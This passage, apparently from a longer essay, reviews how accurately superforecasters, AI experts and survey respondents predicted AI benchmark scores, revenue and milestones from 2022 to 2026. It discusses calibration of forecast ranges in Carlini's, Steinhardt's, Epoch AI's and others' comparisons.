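The two groups of novices did not differ significantly, so the models gave no detectable help. Superforecasters came closest to the results and virologists were furthest off, although the ranking is uncertain with so few people in each group. Much of the virologists' error came from greatly overestimating how novices with only the internet would do, which had nothing to do with AI. The virologists' median forecasts for the two groups of novices differed by 10 percentage points and the superforecasters' by 8, so the superforecasters were hardly more accurate about how much the models would help.

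## Forecasts of future AI abilities by readers, experts and forecasters

Players of the 2023 quiz were predicting a model that already existed, so someone who knew GPT-4 well enough could in principle have got every answer right. Someone forecasting what AI will do in 2030 can't know the system that way, and also has to guess how much companies will spend, whether researchers will find new methods, and whether anyone will run the relevant test and publish the score. The forecast is usually about the best system in the world on a certain date, and one release can change which system that is. In late 2024 the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to about 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model.

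Forecasters also get feedback more slowly than quiz players, who learned the result within seconds. A forecaster may wait years and by then misremember the forecast. A forecaster's errors also tend to be correlated. If AI improves faster than someone expected, that person will probably be too low on many questions at once, so 30 answers about the future give less evidence of skill than 30 unrelated ones would.

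### Carlini's survey and its ranges

In November 2024, Carlini launched a survey of roughly 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Half were yes-or-no questions, which readers answered with a probability. For the other half, readers gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the true value. He defined an "AI system" as anything that works without human input, including a language model that can run programs or search the internet. Carlini argued that people easily forget what they once thought impossible, so readers who left an email address would get a reminder of their answers every January from 2026 to 2030.

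A calibrated person who gives 15 such ranges should expect to miss one or two. A range must also be narrow enough to be useful, since one from zero to a billion is nearly always right but provides no useful information.

Carlini judged the answers before the outcomes were known. In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), he reported that the readers' ranges for competitive programming were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it was. For example, if ten people are each 90% sure of their forecast for a score out of 100, and five say it will be between 20 and 40 while the other five say between 60 and 80, at least five must be wrong because the ranges don't overlap.

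More exactly, let *c*(*x*) be the share of readers' ranges that contain the value *x*, and suppose it is never above 0.5. Whatever probabilities we assign to the possible answers, the average chance that a reader's range contains the answer is the expected value of *c*(*x*), which can't be above 0.5 either. The readers claimed 0.9, so no single set of probabilities could justify all their ranges.

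Luck is a poor explanation for disagreement on this scale, because most readers were presumably working from the same public news about AI. Any differences in their information weaken the argument a little, since readers with different information didn't need to share a single view. If everyone were calibrated, 10% of ranges would miss on average, so half or more could miss on at most one question in five. A single question with this pattern could therefore be bad luck.

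These questions had no answers yet, so Carlini couldn't have picked them for their surprising answers, as he may have done in the quiz. But the overlap of the ranges doesn't show whether people expected too much or too little, or which of them were overconfident.

### Two of the questions in late 2026

It is now fairly clear that readers' ranges for competitive programming were likely to be too low if they excluded results near the top. When readers answered, OpenAI's latest result at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, was the 49th percentile, in 2024. Its system reached the 98th percentile in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Ginsburg (2026) reports in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that an AI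 system working under the contestants' time limits scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 contest, compared with 498.27 for the best human.

Adult professionals did no better against AI at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026, where an OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that it also won the contest's other division, on an open-ended problem that the organisers had chosen to favour humans. An OpenAI researcher said during the event that the company's system would have failed on most of the algorithm problems six months earlier. The survey's deadlines have not yet arrived, but any reader whose range stopped below the level of the best human programmers has already underestimated AI.

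Carlini also found that many readers thought AI would probably not prove any famous conjectures. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes dozens of open problems that AI, or people relying heavily on it, solved within a few months. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous conjecture, on 20 November 2026.

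Whether that proof counts depends on how strictly one reads Carlini's condition that the system gets no human input. OpenAI's October 2026 release is harder to exclude. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes 722 papers on 372 open problems, of which OpenAI counts 63% as fully solved. Complete computer-checked proofs accompany 42%. One of these rules out any zeros of the Riemann zeta function with real part above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians had ruled them out only in a thin, narrowing region. Another paper settles Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions by proving that no algorithm can tell for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions.

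OpenAI's model got these results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9%. This low rate may help explain why zero seemed so likely. A person who pictures an AI working on one conjecture can reasonably expect it to fail, but the question was about all famous conjectures together. If there were 100 of them and AI had an independent 3% chance of proving each, the chance of no proofs would be about 5%.

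The quiz uses log loss, so how badly a reader did depends on how sure they were. If the answer is at least one proof, a reader who gave zero proofs a 60% chance would have a loss of 0.92, and one who gave it 95% would have a loss of 3.00. A reader whose 90% range ran from zero to ten may still turn out to be right.

### The case for wide error bars

Carlini (2025) wrote *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* in March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic. He said he wouldn't be surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years. He also wouldn't be surprised if, in five years, they were only cheaper and somewhat better than the models of 2025. He thought something in between was more likely than either, but that ruling out either one was a mistake.

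Carlini's main argument is that no law limits language models in the way that physics prevents a tower or hot air balloon from ever reaching the Moon. People have proposed limits, but models had already passed several of them. He lists a few proposed limits: that models can't learn from a handful of examples, become better than their training data, reason beyond a fixed number of steps, or produce new knowledge. By his account, the first three were already partly wrong. The fourth was perhaps the last barrier he could think of, and he admitted that it was hard to define. Models passed it with the mathematical results of 2026, on any ordinary reading.

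Carlini granted that language models may have a limit even if none is known. He believed that something fundamental would stop them from improving exponentially, although he had "no earthly idea" what. His example of a plateau was the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget grew about fortyfold in its first seven years, and astronauts reached the Moon, but then the money shrank and nobody had gone back by the time he wrote. An observer in the 1960s who extended the trend would have expected a lunar base. Carlini thought language models might stall for similar reasons, since much of their progress had come from spending more on each training run.

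Carlini, a specialist who studied language models for a living, also used his own mistakes as evidence. Looking back at his talks from about 2018 to 2021, he wrote, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind." He had considered language models toys for research, and held that view through GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Around 2021 he was confident that a system trained to predict the next word would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

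Carlini suggested that sceptics write down the least impressive demonstration that would change their minds, and reread what they wrote in a year or two. He also offered to write a paper with anyone who could name a set of tasks that are trivial for people and that no model would soon solve. He put the chance that models would solve such tasks at about 70%, stating his own confidence as a number, as he had asked his survey's readers to do.

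### Benchmark forecasts for 2023

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on several benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasts for 2022 were far too low. On MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, the forecasters predicted 12.7%, but the best model reached about 50%.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts in July 2022 and scored everybody a year later. By 30 June 2023 the best results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, the benchmark of academic and professional subjects. He ranked the forecasters as follows, from best to worst:

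| Forecasters | How they did |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts | Well calibrated, slightly better than Steinhardt |
| Steinhardt | A little too high on MATH, a little too low on MMLU |
| AI experts in a 2022 tournament | Similar central estimates to his, but probably too sure of the upper limit |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Probably too low |
| Hypermind | Good on MATH, but the MMLU result was far outside their range |

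The two middle places, held by the superforecasters and the AI experts, are provisional. Their tournament asked about 2024 and 2030, not 2023, so Steinhardt judged both groups by Metaculus's updated forecasts for 2024. A calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile should have a 5% chance of being exceeded. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. For the AI experts, the chances were 15% and 30%. The experts were closer to 5%, but both groups were too confident that progress would stay below their 95th percentiles.

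Steinhardt and the experts had almost the same central estimate for MATH in 2024, 80.7% and 80%. His 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%, a difference that cut the chance of an overshoot from 15% to 7%. He attributes the difference to practice in calibration, since beginners rarely realise how wide a 95% range has to be. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters set their 95th percentile for MATH too low, at 55%, because they hadn't taken account of Minerva, a Google model that had just raised the best score from 7% to 50%.

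A year earlier, Steinhardt's impression had been that experts were even worse than forecasters. He thinks the change came partly from how people made their predictions. His earlier impression came from hallway conversations, whereas the tournament's experts wrote down numbers and had a small financial incentive to be accurate. Experts who volunteer for a tournament may also be better at forecasting than those who don't. The comparison rests on two benchmarks, and Steinhardt was evaluating his own forecasts along with everyone else's.

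### Forecasts for 2025

A much larger group made predictions for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, scored the predictions of 421 people who had answered a survey by the AI Digest. Most had found the survey through the organisers' newsletter and posts on X. About three quarters had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The respondents were more optimistic about AI's abilities than the general public, and probably than most researchers.

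| Question | Value when people answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing real software | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
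| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for benchmarks were good, except for a large miss on Cybench. Some forecasters had doubted that companies would publish high scores on a test of hacking skill, so their forecasts were more about publicity than ability. Forecasters underestimated revenue the most. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and actual revenue grew about 4.8 times in the year. The same people overestimated how much the public would worry.

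Respondents could also give 80% ranges, which contrast with the scattered ranges in Carlini's survey. When Epoch AI's figures are weighted by the number of ranges, 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained the true value, very close to the 80% expected with perfect calibration. For revenue and public concern together, 65% did. Only a minority of respondents gave ranges, probably the more careful ones, and everyone was predicting the same few outcomes. Still, the benchmark ranges show that people can be calibrated about AI a year ahead, at least when they have a past score to start from.

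The survey also covered OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for the rating on models acting autonomously, and 30% for the rating on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The average log loss of those forecasts is 0.72, about the same as answering 50% every time. Forecasters had doubted that models would give much help to people without expertise. They underestimated the models, as the biology experts did in their forecast about virology troubleshooting.

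People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone who predicts next year's scores well may still be badly wrong about the next decade, and vice versa.

The clearest overestimate is in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superhuman. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and the project raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. A forecast can therefore overestimate the pace of progress and still be more accurate than one that expects little change.

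### Forecasts for 2026

The AI blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) published ten forecasts for the year in January and an early scoring of them in August. In each of five areas, the blogger gave AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one.

| Area | Easier task (about 80%) | Harder task (about 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
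| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story: close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival: not yet |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game: not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

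The blogger concluded that mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, organising and video were about on track, and milestones overall were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The forecast probabilities look more accurate than that conclusion suggests. If they were calibrated, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August, with more than four months left, it had done or probably done three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones. The blogger's criticism is about timing, and ten tasks are too few to show whether a probability of 80% should have been 90%.

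The scoring is less reliable for two reasons. The blogger relied heavily on AI models to check which tasks AI had done, and the models sometimes gave conflicting answers, for instance about the birthday party. The blogger also chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. The blogger thought unreliability and poor judgment would hurt AI most in planning a wedding, which involves months of negotiation with caterers and photographers.

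Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months and found that most had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts were closer but still expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and not by much. Someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Todd says he underestimated progress too, although critics had accused his 2025 forecast of repeating company hype.

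Knowledge of AI therefore seems to have helped in both Todd's and Steinhardt's comparisons, and general forecasting skill did not make up for the lack of it. But company leaders know about unreleased models and decide how much to spend on new ones, so their record is partly due to inside information. The biology laboratory trial, where superforecasters came closest, is an exception. However, forecasters there had to predict what people would achieve with AI, which is harder to infer from a benchmark than what the AI can do by itself.
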